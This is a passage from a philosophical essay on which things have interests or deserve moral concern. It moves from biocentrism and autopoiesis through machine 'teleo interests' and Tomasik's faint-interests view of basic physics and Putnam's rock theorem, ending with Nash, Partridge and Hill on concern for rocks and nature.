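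He distinguished whether a thing counts from how much it counts. A biocentrist can therefore say that a lettuce counts and still eat it.

In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor offered an explanation of why being alive should give a thing interests. He described each organism as a "teleological center of life", meaning that its activity is directed at ends. Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, quotes the full definition, on which an organism's inner workings and outward behaviour all tend to keep it in existence and let it reproduce and adapt to change. A plant's roots grow towards water and its leaf pores close in a drought, and uprooting the plant defeats all of this. Nothing in a rock works towards an end, and the rock lasts because the bonds between its minerals are strong.

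Taylor also claimed that all living things, including humans, have equal worth, and that we owe them compensation when we harm them. Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected in a 1987 review that each of us would then have hundreds of conflicting obligations. That is a good objection to equal worth, but a biocentrist can reject equal worth and still hold that all living things have interests.

A more basic difficulty is that "tending towards an end" is vague. The boulder from the first section tends towards the bottom of the valley. Gary Varner's *In Nature's Interests?* (1998) has a more exact criterion, which uses evolution to decide which tendencies count. An organism has what Varner calls a biological interest in something if and only if that thing would fulfil a biological function of one of the organism's parts. An effect of a part is its biological function if and only if:

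1. the effect results from the organism's having that part, and
2. the organism has that part because producing the effect was adaptive for its ancestors.

Varner used the example of a sailor who needs vitamin C without knowing it to show that even people have interests that do not come from their desires. Plants have leaves because capturing light helped earlier plants to survive and reproduce, so a plant has a biological interest in light. A boulder rolls downhill, but not because rolling downhill helped earlier boulders to survive and reproduce, so it has no biological interest in getting to the bottom.

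Varner's criterion oddly makes interests depend on history. The first cell on Earth had no ancestors for which anything could have been adaptive, so it would have had no biological interests, even if it took in nutrients and repaired itself just as its descendants did. Yet whether a poison is bad for a cell seems to depend on what the poison does to the cell rather than on the cell's ancestry.

### How sugar becomes food

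The biological approach looks at how a system works now. Varela developed it with Humberto Maturana, and they called the central idea autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, explains it through the bacterial cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell make its components, including the membrane around it. The membrane holds the reacting molecules together so the reactions can continue. Molecules constantly enter and leave the cell, but the pattern that produces them stays the same.

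In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a very simple self-producing system on a two-dimensional grid. Particles of raw material and a few catalysts drifted at random. The catalysts turned raw material into links, and the links joined into chains, which sometimes closed into a ring. The ring let raw material in but kept the catalysts and nearly all the links inside. When a piece of the ring decayed, the ring could repair itself.

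Varela then argues that self-production gives a cell a perspective. By making its own boundary, the cell separates itself from its surroundings. It becomes an individual for which events can have consequences, because some events help its self-production continue and others stop it. Varela distinguishes the cell's environment, which a chemist could describe without mentioning the cell, from its "world", which is the same surroundings understood by how they affect the cell's continued existence.

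Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, describes the example of a bacterium in water that contains more sugar in some places than in others. Receptors in the bacterium's membrane detect the local concentration of sugar. The bacterium tumbles about until it happens to face a direction in which the concentration rises, and then swims forward by rotating its flagella, the long filaments that propel it. The bacterium's movements and what it senses therefore depend on each other.

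The sugar and the difference in its concentration are real, but the sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it to keep the bacterium going. Without the bacterium, the sugar would have the same chemistry, but it would not be food. Varela remarks that rocks and crystal beads do not single out sugar gradients as meaningful among all their possible physical interactions. He thinks that singling something out in this way requires a perspective, and that only something that actively produces itself can have one.

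Thompson calls the bacterium's activity sense-making. He connects it with the philosopher Hans Jonas's view that every organism has an "absolute interest" in its own being and continuation. Jonas based this view on metabolism, because an organism dies if it stops replacing its matter. A rock can last a billion years with the same atoms.

### What self-production leaves out

In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, another philosopher in this tradition, pointed out that self-production alone cannot explain why starving is worse for a bacterium than being well fed. A system either produces itself or does not, and a starving bacterium still does. With self-production alone, the theory could treat only the bacterium's death as a loss.

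Self-production alone is also too easy to achieve to give something interests. Varela reports that the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi's group made microscopic droplets in which a reaction produces the molecules that form the droplet's surface. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, discusses artificial systems that regenerate their membranes in a similar way but have no internal metabolism and do not adjust to changes in their surroundings. They last while conditions allow and then fall apart, and it is hard to see how anything could go better or worse for them before that.

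Di Paolo therefore added a requirement that he calls adaptivity. An adaptive system can distinguish conditions that bring it closer to the limits of its viability, beyond which it disintegrates, from conditions that take it further away, and it acts accordingly. It may move, as the bacterium does to get away from a toxin, or it may change the conditions themselves. The requirement has to be for a general ability and not for success in every case, since a poison that a cell cannot detect is still bad for it.

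A rock also has limits. Frost can widen a crack until the rock is close to splitting. But no process in the rock responds to the crack, so on Di Paolo's account the rock is not worse off for being closer to splitting.

A thermostat responds to change, but it regulates the temperature of the room, and it would carry on in the same way if this wore it out. A laptop comes closer to being adaptive, because it regulates its own condition by slowing its processor when it overheats. However, it does not make its own parts, and engineers decided how hot it may get. Followers of Varela would say that the laptop has no self for the regulation to serve. That reply is reasonable, but it means that adaptivity alone does not explain why things matter to a bacterium. The explanation also depends on the claim that self-production creates a self for them to matter to.

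### Flames, crystals and viruses

A candle flame resembles a cell more than a rock does. Its heat melts the wax and vaporises the liquid that the wick draws up, and the vapour burns. Hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air. The flame maintains the conditions for its own burning, its matter is constantly replaced, and it goes out if this exchange stops. So self-maintenance, meaning activity by which a system keeps itself in existence, is not unique to life. Yet Villalobos and Ward (2015) point out in *Living Systems* that nobody says a flame burns wax in order to survive, or that it values oxygen.

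Varela can exclude the flame because it does not build a boundary or make the wax and wick it depends on. Di Paolo can exclude it because it does not regulate itself. A flame that is short of fuel does shrink, and so uses less fuel, but it shrinks only because less vapour is reaching it, so the shortage and the response are the same event. In a bacterium, the receptors that detect a fall in sugar and the motor that responds are distinct from the metabolism that needs the sugar. There could well be chemical systems halfway between the two, in which case the boundary of life is blurred. Varner's criterion excludes the flame more simply, because flames pass on nothing for natural selection to work on. One candle can light another, but the new flame's features come from its own wick and wax.

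A salt crystal in brine grows, and a chipped corner may fill in again, which looks like repair. But the crystal takes its ions from the brine rather than producing them, and if somebody lifts it out, it stops growing but stays intact. So it fails both biological tests. Ordinary crystals fail Varner's test too, although the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that clay crystals on the early Earth copied their defects from layer to layer and underwent natural selection. If he was right, some minerals came close to having functions.

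Varela's and Varner's criteria give different results for viruses. Outside a host cell a virus does nothing to maintain itself, and inside one, the cell's machinery makes the new viruses. By Varela's criterion, then, a virus has no more perspective than a crystal. But its coat protein fits the host's receptors because fitting them helped earlier viruses to multiply, and this is the kind of history that Varner's definition requires. If a virus is an organism, smallpox therefore has a biological interest in coming into contact with unvaccinated people. Varner could answer that a virus is not an organism, but he would then need an account of what an organism is, and the obvious candidates are accounts like Varela's. Biocentrists who rely on evolved functions may therefore need the biological approach as well.

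### Whether bacteria feel anything

If a bacterium has a perspective, it might also have feelings. The biologist Lynn Margulis thought so, and wrote with Dorion Sagan that every self-producing cell is conscious. Her view would end the dispute between sentientists and biocentrists over living things made of cells, because all of those living things would be sentient.

Varela's position shifted. In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, he said that an amoeba is sentient in the sense that it distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't, but he would not credit it with consciousness of pain or pleasure. In later work with Andreas Weber, he followed Jonas in attributing a subjective perspective to even the simplest organisms.

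Thompson examines how one might argue from sense-making to feeling: a living system responds to things as good or bad for it, these responses involve attraction and repulsion, and attraction and repulsion feel pleasant or unpleasant. He accepts the start of this argument but finds the step to feeling unsupported. A bacterium could respond to what is good for it without feeling anything, and neither Jonas nor Varela explains why this would be impossible.

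Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue that the earliest cells needed feelings to cope with a changing environment, because without them behaviour would be rigid and reflex-like. Thompson asks why flexible behaviour should need feelings if a cell's ability to regulate itself already explains it. Reber and Baluška also point out that anaesthetics, which make people unconscious, stop some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, from responding to stimuli. But anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so a paramecium that stops responding has not necessarily lost any feelings.

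Thompson concludes that there is a plausible case that all life is sentient, but not proof. He also finds the case for restricting sentience to animals inconclusive. So it remains possible that the gardener's plant has a perspective but no feelings, and a sentientist who says that only feelings can supply a perspective needs to argue against that possibility. Railton's test is whether anything can matter to the being itself. This does not obviously help, because Thompson and the sentientist will disagree about whether sugar matters to a bacterium.

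### Whose purpose is it?

Unlike Varela, Maturana did not find value in cells. He held that living things are natural phenomena like any other, and that what happens in them has no goal and is neither good nor bad. On this view, when a bacterium swims towards sugar, the purpose comes from the observer watching it.

Villalobos and Ward use Maturana's position to criticize Varela and Thompson. Both sides describe a cell in the same way, as a circular process that keeps itself going through exchanges with its surroundings. Villalobos and Ward argue that nothing about purpose or value follows from that description. They think the talk of purposes comes instead from the conviction that we know life from the inside. On this reasoning, we are living beings, we have purposes and things matter to us, so we have no reason to deny the same of other living beings.

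The view that all living things have interests and rocks do not is understandable, but it needs support. We have brains as well as being alive, and our purposes might depend on our brains. To know whether bacteria also have purposes, we would first have to know whether purposes come from something we share with bacteria, such as being alive, or from something we don't, such as having a brain.

Varela's writings illustrate the difficulty. In the 1997 paper, he wrote that a cell acts on what it lacks so that it can continue as the thing it is, and immediately added that "no teleology is implied" by the words "so that". Five years later, though his description of the cell had hardly changed, he and Weber wrote that value is present in the simplest organisms.

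Chemotaxis, the movement of cells along chemical gradients, complicates the sugar story further. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolize. The bacterium responds to whatever fits its receptors, which usually, but not always, benefits it. A defender of Varela can say that the bacterium makes a mistake when it swims towards a chemical it cannot use, and that a mistake requires a standard, which must be the bacterium's own survival. A follower of Maturana will say that the observer, not the bacterium, compares the swimming with survival.

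It is a fact, whatever attitude an observer takes, that sugar keeps a bacterium going and that oxygen keeps a flame going. To conclude that either is good for the system it sustains, one must also assume that keeping going is an end for that system. Di Paolo's adaptivity makes this assumption more plausible for a bacterium than for a flame, because the bacterium's behaviour is organized around its limits. But adaptivity does not prove the assumption, and Maturana's followers can describe all the same behaviour without it. Villalobos and Ward allow that Varela and Thompson might find some other justification for speaking of purposes.

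### The bee that cannot sting

Even if organisms have purposes or functions of their own, fulfilling them may not be the same as faring well. The philosopher Wayne Sumner argued in 1996 that biocentrists confuse how excellent a specimen something is with how well its life goes for it. A person can look back on her life with pride in how fully she developed her talents, yet wish that she had spent more time with her friends. She was an excellent specimen, but her life could have gone better *for her*. Sumner thinks that claims about what is good for plants are claims about what makes them excellent specimens.

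Dussault extends the criticism to Varner with two examples. A honeybee's sting functions to protect the hive, and a bee that uses it typically dies. A bee with a defective sting might live longer and suffer less, so the defect would be good for her. Salmon have evolved the ability to return to the river where they hatched, and they typically spawn and die there. A salmon that lost this ability and stayed at sea would probably be better off. If evolved functions don't always serve the welfare of these animals, it would be strange if the same functions constituted welfare in a plant.

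Sumner thinks the missing element is a point of view. On his account, a being's welfare depends on its attitudes for and against the conditions of its life, although he does not rule out another account of how a life can go well for the one who lives it. Showing that a function belongs to a thing by nature is not enough, since, as Dussault notes, a rock's ability to fall also belongs to it by nature. Varela's perspective is a candidate for the other account. But a biocentrist who adopts it faces the objection from Maturana's followers, and Sumner's own idea of a point of view requires a fairly unified mental life, which a bacterium presumably lacks.

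Dussault concedes that plants have no welfare, but argues that they can still be healthy or unhealthy and that this may be enough for moral concern. His proposal keeps the boundary where biocentrists want it, because a rock can be neither. It also fits the case of the bee, whose defective sting is a fault in her even if it saves her life. But health and welfare can conflict, as they do for the salmon. If we are concerned for its health, we should want its homing ability to work, but if we are concerned for its welfare, we should hope that it gets lost. Most people who care about the salmon for its own sake would probably hope that it gets lost, which suggests that health matters to them mainly as a means. A plant has no welfare that could conflict with its health, so Dussault's proposal may be easier to accept for plants, but it is also harder to say why a plant's health should matter for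 its own sake.

Varner later gave up biocentrism. In a 2012 book he took sentience as the test of what counts morally.

### Tractors and other machines

Critics of biocentrism often argue that its reasoning would also give machines interests. Oil is good for a tractor in much the way that water is good for wheat. Steve Sapontzis, whom Dussault quotes, concludes that neither the tractor nor the wheat has interests and that both "goods" really belong to the farmer. Frederik Kaufman argued in 1994 that if trees have interests then so do machines, and that having interests must therefore require a capacity for preferences. Robin Attfield, a biocentrist, replied in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* that preferences are sufficient for interests but not necessary. Biocentrists who accept this reply still have to decide whether machines have interests.

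The usual answer is that a machine's ends come from its users, while an organism's ends are its own. Domesticated wheat weakens this answer. Wild wheat scatters its ripe grain, but domesticated wheat holds on to it because for thousands of years people replanted the grain they managed to harvest. This trait exists to serve human purposes, yet a biocentrist would not say that it gives wheat fewer interests of its own. Tractors also have a history of selection. Manufacturers copied the designs that worked and dropped the ones that failed, so a tractor has an oil pump partly because oil pumps kept earlier tractors running. If a history of selection gives a plant interests, it is not clear why it would not also give a tractor interests.

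John Basl, a philosopher at Northeastern University, accepts this consequence. He and Ronald Sandler argued in 2013 that if organisms without feelings have a good of their own, so do artefacts. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* he calls interests of this kind "teleo interests", because they come from the way a system is organized towards ends. He distinguishes them from psychological interests, which require attitudes. A creature like Smithies's Blob would therefore lack psychological interests.

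Writing around 2014, Basl held that we may treat the machines of the time as if they did not count. He argued that we had no evidence that they were conscious, and that even someone who suspected they were would have no evidence of what they liked or disliked. Anyone applying his argument to present-day AI systems would need to defend this claim about evidence again. Basl relies on the principle that we are excused for failing in an obligation we could not possibly have known about. This principle excuses the failure without denying that the obligation exists. It would also excuse us for ignoring a rock's likes and dislikes, if the rock had any that we could not have known about.

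This excuse does not cover teleo interests, because a tractor's functions are listed in its manual. Basl thinks these interests are also irrelevant in practice, and there are some good reasons to agree. Ploughing with a tractor and changing its oil both serve its functions, so its interests seldom conflict with its owner's. When they do conflict, as when the owner sells it for scrap, the owner's interests could easily outweigh interests that nobody feels. In 1998, Varner similarly ranked biological interests below the satisfaction of desires.

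This gives biocentrists little support, because the same ranking applies to the weed. If the weed and the tractor have only unfelt functions, and the tractor's are too slight to consider, then the weed's probably are too. To give the weed more weight, a biocentrist has to show that something besides functions matters, and the best candidate is that the weed produces and regulates itself. The rock has no interests on either version. It does not regulate itself, and its hardness is not there because it served any purpose.

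## The view that even the simplest systems have faint interests

Sentientists and biocentrists both draw a boundary that excludes rocks. On a third view, moral concern shrinks as systems get simpler but never reaches zero. A plant has weaker interests than a mouse, a rock has weaker interests than a plant, and even a proton has some.

One route to this view is panpsychism, the theory that everything has some form of consciousness. Chalmers suggested in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that even thermostats may have experiences, and that if they do, experience is probably everywhere. He treats whether a thermostat has experiences as a further fact about it, beyond how it works.

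Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues differently. His main essay on the subject, on his website Reducing Suffering, is the fullest defence of caring about basic physics. Tomasik does not believe in Chalmers's further facts. He thinks a complete physical description of a person leaves nothing out, and that "conscious" is a label we give to some physical processes, much as "table" is a label for some arrangements of matter. His case therefore depends on observable similarities between protons and us, not on a claim that protons have a hidden inner life.

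### A hot stove and two protons

A reflex pulls your hand away when you touch a hot stove, and two protons repel each other when they are close together. Tomasik points out that both can be described as a system withdrawing when a certain condition holds. The reflex involves vastly more physical detail, but he finds it hard to say where, between the protons and the hand, a process becomes too simple to matter.

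He similarly compares an animal to a metal ball. Gravity, a magnet and a gust of wind may all act on the ball at once. The ball takes in these forces, sums them and moves in the direction of the total. An animal also takes in information, combines it and acts on the result.

Tomasik expects many people to say that they care no more about unconscious reflexes than about protons. He asks them to suppose that the burn also has many effects elsewhere in the brain, which makes it "neurally famous" and so more conscious. He then asks them to suppose that the protons' repulsion disturbs many nearby particles and leaves traces from which a physicist could later work out what happened, which would make it "physically famous". If neural fame makes a burn matter more, perhaps physical fame makes the repulsion matter slightly more.

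### Why Tomasik thinks consciousness comes in degrees

Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, imagines giving a stranger a full description of what your brain does, without words like "feeling" or "awareness". The stranger would probably decide, wrongly, that you were an automaton. Tomasik concludes that we should not trust the same instinct when we judge that an insect or a simpler system is not conscious. This is a fair warning, but the instinct's unreliability is not evidence that these systems are conscious.

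Tomasik also looks for a boundary within the brain. Some neuroscientists think that a signal becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory and speech to use it. But broadcasting can be more or less wide, and he expects any other proposed cutoff to be just as fuzzy. He defines a computation as any lawlike transition from input conditions to output conditions. Under this definition, every physical process is a computation, and the brain's computations are unusually complex ones.

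In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), Tomasik explains his view to Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at the organisation, which makes grants and was investigating which beings deserve moral concern. Tomasik pictures a concept as a cluster in a space where similar things lie close together. The further something lies from the centre, the less it fits the concept, but nothing is infinitely far away, so everything fits at least slightly. For example, a turtle might fit "mammal" to 0.1%, while a human might fit "conscious" to 99% and an electron to about 0.01%. If moral weight depends on how well a thing fits "conscious", everything has some moral weight.

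Muehlhauser found Tomasik's position a strange way to use concepts and called it "pan-everythingism about everything". He would not call an electron furniture, even to a tiny degree. He also would not tell someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine to be slightly fond of sea slugs on the grounds that sea slugs are not infinitely different from it.

Tomasik replied that we can ignore such tiny degrees of fit in conversation, but an agent trying to maximize something may not be able to. A machine maximizing the number of tables would have to decide to what degree an electron counts as a table. If that degree were above zero, enough electrons would be worth more than one ordinary table. Similarly, he thinks a single electron would never affect a practical decision, but the universe contains so many that together they might matter.

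The machine needs a rule for electrons, but the rule could be that they count for nothing. The argument from distance also leads to implausible conclusions. A rock is not infinitely far from the concept "thief", so by the same reasoning it is very slightly a thief and deserves a very slight punishment. Tomasik's main essay limits his claim to "sufficiently broad concepts" such as life and beauty, which may exclude "thief", but nothing in the argument from distance justifies that limit.

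Tomasik has another argument that avoids this problem. He argues that because physics contains no sudden jump between simple and complex systems, the value we place on them should not jump either. But a quantity can change without jumping and still be zero over a wide range. In many countries, people who earn less than a certain amount pay no income tax, and those who earn slightly more pay a few pence. Moral concern could work in the same way. Any precise threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but we can think that protons fall far below the threshold without specifying exactly where it is. Tomasik's view comes close to this if he treats extremely small weights as zero, and according to Open Philanthropy's notes, he and Muehlhauser might then agree about most particular cases.

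### Putnam's theorem about rocks

Tomasik also appeals to a result that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states are organized and not on what it is made of. On one version of functionalism, anything that runs the right program has a mind. Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system open to outside influences runs every program of a certain kind, so functionalism would imply that a rock has a mind.

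*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out the proof. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules that determine which state comes next. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, producing the sequence ABABABA over seven steps. In the proof, a rock runs this program between 12:00 and 12:07.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings constantly alter it.
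2. Divide the period into seven minutes, and group together all the states that the rock passes through in each minute. Call the groups s1 to s7.
3. Say that the rock is in state A whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state B whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
4. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the program requires.

The same method works for a much more complicated automaton, including one whose states follow the same sequence as those of a person in pain. It only requires labeling the rock's states to match.

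Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if it would go from state A to state B however it had reached A, so passing through the right states once is not enough. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state with no label. The program may also have rules for states that never come up in a particular run, and Putnam's labels don't cover those. Chalmers compares the rock to a videotape of his life, which could go through the same sequence of states as he did but could not have responded differently if events had been different.

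This requirement is easy to meet for simple automata. Chalmers shows that a system can run any automaton that takes no inputs if it contains a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever state it is put in. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial, and he thinks most physical systems probably contain some sort of clock. So his main defence is that automata of this kind are too simple to describe a mind.

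He proposes automata whose states have many parts, like the neurons in a brain. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules for how the parts affect one another must hold even for combinations that never occur. A rock could not run a complex automaton of this sort. One could get around these requirements by making every part keep a record of all the others, but with only three parts the system would triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

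Tomasik accepts functionalism and therefore allows that a rock has some degree of mental life, an implication Putnam found absurd and took as a reason to reject functionalism. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares Putnam's argument to saying that being a table can't be a matter of structure, because one could find a table shape in any large block of stone by mentally carving away the rest. We don't conclude that the block is a table. Some things are more naturally described as tables than others, and he thinks the same is true of programs.

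So he suggests counting every interpretation of a system, but giving more weight to the natural ones, meaning those that are simple, reliable, and still correct when circumstances change. The system's value is then the sum of V × w over all interpretations, where V is the moral value of the computation the system performs under an interpretation, and w is that interpretation's weight. One option is to halve the weight for each extra bit of information needed to state the interpretation, so ten more bits would reduce it to about a thousandth. Interpreting the molecules in a wall as a thirsty dog's brain would get almost no weight. If a real dog's brain is sending thirst signals, we can predict that the dog will look for water, but interpreting the wall as a thirsty dog's brain doesn't help us predict anything about the wall.

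In this scheme, Tomasik treats Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened as one factor among several. He does not make it compulsory because he shares a worry that Mark Bishop raises in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), a reply to Chalmers. Suppose a program is conscious when it runs on a certain input, and we delete all the branches that this input never uses. The trimmed program does nearly the same things. It would be odd if removing instructions that were never going to run made it less conscious. This is a real difficulty for Chalmers, who mentions a similar argument by Tim Maudlin and says it needs a separate discussion.

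Putnam's theorem gives little support to the view that a rock has interests. If all interpretations count equally, the rock is in agony and in bliss at the same time, along with every other mental state that a program could produce. If natural interpretations count for more, as Tomasik proposes, the agony and bliss almost disappear, leaving trivial computations such as changing from one state to another. Chalmers already grants that every system runs a program with a single state, and that most run one with two. Tomasik needs to show that such programs have moral value, which the theorem doesn't establish.

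### Which similarities matter

Any two things share some description if it is abstract enough. "When a certain condition holds, withdraw" fits both a retractable tape measure and a bank that stops lending to a failing company. In Tomasik's example, if "reinforcement" means doing something and then doing it to a greater degree, a falling ball reinforces its falling because it speeds up.

When a person touches a hot stove, the burn and the pain are bad for them, and pulling the hand away helps. People with severe spinal injuries can have a similar reflex in a leg they cannot feel, and nobody thinks the leg's movement is in itself a misfortune for them. So moving away, the feature the hand shares with the protons, doesn't seem to matter even in the hand's case.

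Tomasik lists more promising features when he describes what agony probably involves. The brain classifies a stimulus as bad, attends to its source, learns to avoid it and forms unpleasant memories of it. The person tries to escape, even at the expense of other things she values. A mouse that has burned its paw does much of this. It may avoid the hot plate the next day and go hungry rather than cross it. Two protons repel each other the same way the millionth time as the first, and neither gives up anything to get away. The metal ball's motion reflects the combined forces on it, but the ball does not reject one option because it prefers another.

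Being "physically famous" also does little to show that a simple system has interests. A meteorite that leaves a huge crater is physically famous, but this doesn't make the impact any worse for the meteorite. Activity that spreads through a brain matters because of what it does there, such as making the person notice the pain and dread the next one. The traces of a particle collision may let a physicist reconstruct it, but they have no comparable effect on the particles.

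Tomasik could reply that learning and attention are built out of simpler processes that occur everywhere in physics. But the parts of a thing need not have even a small share of what makes the whole important. Tomasik discusses a similar objection from Augustine Lee, who points out that a car can drive although its steering wheel alone has no "drive"-ness. He calls this a valid point, but answers that how much consciousness we see in simple physics is up to us, and that we should call a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern for it.

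That answer weakens his case. If calling a proton slightly conscious only means that we are slightly concerned about it, its consciousness cannot be our reason for concern. The reason would have to be its similarities to us, and the similarities it clearly has are not the ones that make pain bad.

### Vinding's doubts about widespread suffering

Even if everything is conscious to some degree, some things may not suffer. Tomasik thinks suffering, like consciousness, has no clear cutoff, so his arguments should apply to both. But Magnus Vinding, who also writes about reducing suffering, argues in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* that we have good reasons to doubt that bacteria or electrons suffer, though he accepts that nobody can rule it out.

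He begins with people who have rare genetic conditions and seem to feel no pain, or even no suffering at all. Their brains contain countless particles and process information. If particles and information processing were enough to produce suffering, these people would suffer. The same argument applies to anyone at a moment when they aren't suffering.

Tomasik offers a possible answer in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering about simple processes inside larger systems. He uses a thought experiment in which the citizens of China imitate a brain by telephoning one another. The citizens might be miserable while the mind they produced was relaxed and knew nothing of their misery. Similarly, parts of a contented person's brain might suffer without her being able to tell.

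Vinding anticipates this reply and points out that the processes such people *are* aware of also consist of particles and computations, so particles and computations still can't be sufficient for suffering. This argument works against a panpsychist who thinks a person's experience is simply the sum of her particles' experiences. It works less well against Tomasik, who thinks the whole brain has one kind of consciousness and each of its parts has another. The drawback of Tomasik's answer is that nothing a person reports about her own feelings could then count as evidence for or against suffering in her electrons.

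Vinding next argues that suffering in animals depends on particular genes and complex structures in the brain. If suffering were a general feature of matter, we would expect many more kinds of structure to produce it. He compares suffering to the desire to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share it with one's Instagram followers. We are confident that electrons don't have this desire, because we know roughly what it takes to have it. Vinding admits that suffering is a much broader category, but he thinks what we know about it should still make us doubt that electrons suffer.

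Tomasik agrees about experiences as specific as the concert. He once carried some flies outside in a plastic bag and wondered whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump, a molecule that moves protons across a membrane. He decided it wasn't, because the pump has no vision, no sense of effort and no idea of what it is doing. But he thinks consciousness depends on what a process does, not on which brain structures carry it out. That is a good reply on behalf of a robot that learns from damage and tries to avoid it, but a weaker one for an electron, which does very little of what those structures do. Tomasik can still say that an electron crudely notices and avoids other electrons, but this relies on the same similarity as the one between the hand and the protons.

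Vinding also doubts that the possibility of electrons suffering should affect our priorities. One could hold that no number of tiny discomforts is as bad as a single case of extreme suffering. Campaigning for electrons might also distract people from worse problems, or make everyone who worries about suffering look absurd. He argues that if we take seriously a small chance that electrons suffer, we should also take seriously the chance that concern for them would increase suffering overall.

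### How confident Tomasik is

In the summary of the main essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik writes that he was sceptical at first but has "since come to embrace" the idea that basic physics could deserve significant moral weight. He is more cautious in the preface, where he says he is exploring the idea and is not committed to the reasoning. Later he writes that his heart does not fully embrace the conclusion, which feels cold and abstract compared with suffering he can recognize. He told Open Philanthropy that he had no numerical estimate of an electron's moral weight and disliked the thought that physics could outweigh everything else he cared about.

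He deals with this uncertainty by dividing his resources. One split he finds plausible gives 10% to animals that clearly suffer, 25% to insects and similar creatures, 40% to digital minds that may exist in the far future, and 25% to the most speculative questions, including physics. He also warns against letting any argument from a tiny chance of enormous stakes dominate decisions, since one can invent countless such arguments.

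Tomasik regards panpsychism as a moral attitude towards physical processes, not as a claim that is true or false. He says he feels a little empathy for a water droplet because, like him, it is a collection of molecules that responds to its surroundings. This attitude is not contradictory, but on his account, someone who knows the same physics and feels nothing for the droplet has not overlooked any fact about it.

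## The view that a rock can deserve concern without having interests

Peter Levine, who teaches at Tufts University, imagines in *the tree and the rock* a high seashore rock that the wind has carved into a beautiful shape, and a gnarled pine clinging to the cliff beside it. A storm then washes one of them away. Levine would miss the pine more because its struggle to survive moves him, but he doubts that this is reasonable, since the pine felt nothing and new pines grow, while nobody can replace the rock.

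A person can regret the loss of the rock without thinking that the storm was bad for it. People who hold the fourth position build on this. They can agree with Singer that a stone has no interests and still think that how we treat it matters, so they think it is a mistake to look for a rock's interests. Mogensen took a similar step with Artemis, but Artemis makes judgments that others can respect and a rock does not, so concern for a rock needs a different justification.

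Wanting a rock to survive "for its own sake" can mean two things. Someone may want it to survive because surviving would benefit the rock. This is concern for the rock's sake, and it makes sense only if the rock has interests. Or she may want it to survive, and not as a means to anything else, without thinking that the rock benefits. This is concern about the rock. Someone else might be careful with rocks because of what carelessness does to human beings or reveals about them, which is concern about us.

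### Nash on the rights of rocks

The American historian Roderick Nash, who wrote an essay called *Do Rocks Have Rights?*, thought that non-human things could have rights in a certain sense. In a passage that Partridge quotes in *On the Rights of Nature*, he wrote that if people work out moral rules for treating such things, we could then say that they have rights. For Nash, saying that rocks have rights would mean that "we should be ethical, not merely economic, in our treatment of rocks".

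Nash starts with the rules and uses "rights" as a name for them, whereas Feinberg starts with interests. Partridge thinks they mostly mean different things by "right", which has several senses. What he calls proxy rights really belong to people, as when damage to a historic building violates its owners' rights. Stewardship rights express the idea that a thing is valuable in itself and that we should therefore treat it with respect. Feinberg could deny that rocks have the rights of feeling creatures and still accept that some rocks have stewardship rights.

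Nash does not explain in this sentence why ethics should apply to rocks. A mining company that spares a cliff so that future climbers can enjoy it is acting for ethical and not just economic reasons, but its concern is for the climbers. So the sentence is equally compatible with concern for rocks and concern for people. It rules out only the view that a rock's price determines what we may do with it.

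Partridge goes further by comparing Michelangelo's carving of David from a block of marble with an imagined case in which Coca-Cola paints its logo across Half Dome, the granite face in Yosemite. He forgives Michelangelo but thinks the billboard would be outrageous. Neither rock would care, so the difference cannot lie in what is good for rocks. He says the billboard would violate visitors' rights and show a "meanness and arrogance of spirit", which are both reasons about people. He also says we should preserve such places "for their sakes", because of their grandeur. Since he denies that rocks can care about anything, he presumably means concern about the rock, not a wish to benefit it.

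### Hill on the man who paved his garden

Thomas Hill (1983), in *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a flower garden and a huge old avocado tree. The grass needed cutting and the man wanted more sun, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill asks us to suppose that the harms and benefits of such acts balance out, and that nobody's rights settle the matter. He wants to explain why many people would still feel uneasy.

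Hill does not think the explanation is that plants have interests. Water is good for them, but they don't suffer or desire anything. He also chooses not to rely on Moore's idea that a forest could be valuable in itself. Moore's test is to imagine a universe containing only the forest and ask whether it would be better for the forest to exist than not. Nature lovers and developers will probably answer differently, and he thinks intuition is a poor way to decide between them.

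Hill asks what sort of person would pave the garden. He compares this person to a grandson who pretends to be devoted to his grandmother until he inherits her money, then secretly spits on her grave. The grandson may not have harmed anyone or violated any right, but his act shows that something is wrong with him. Hill suspects that people who see nature only as a resource often lack traits that we have reason to encourage.

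One of these traits is humility. Hill thinks the main obstacle to humility is self-importance, the habit of measuring everything by its relation to oneself and one's own circle. To overcome this habit, people have to learn to feel that other things matter, and they may well learn this partly from mountains and forests. An opponent could object that humility means giving things the importance they really have, so Hill must first show that a mountain has any importance. Hill avoids the objection by making the psychological claim that someone who values nothing in non-sentient nature for its own sake has probably not developed the capacity that humility requires.

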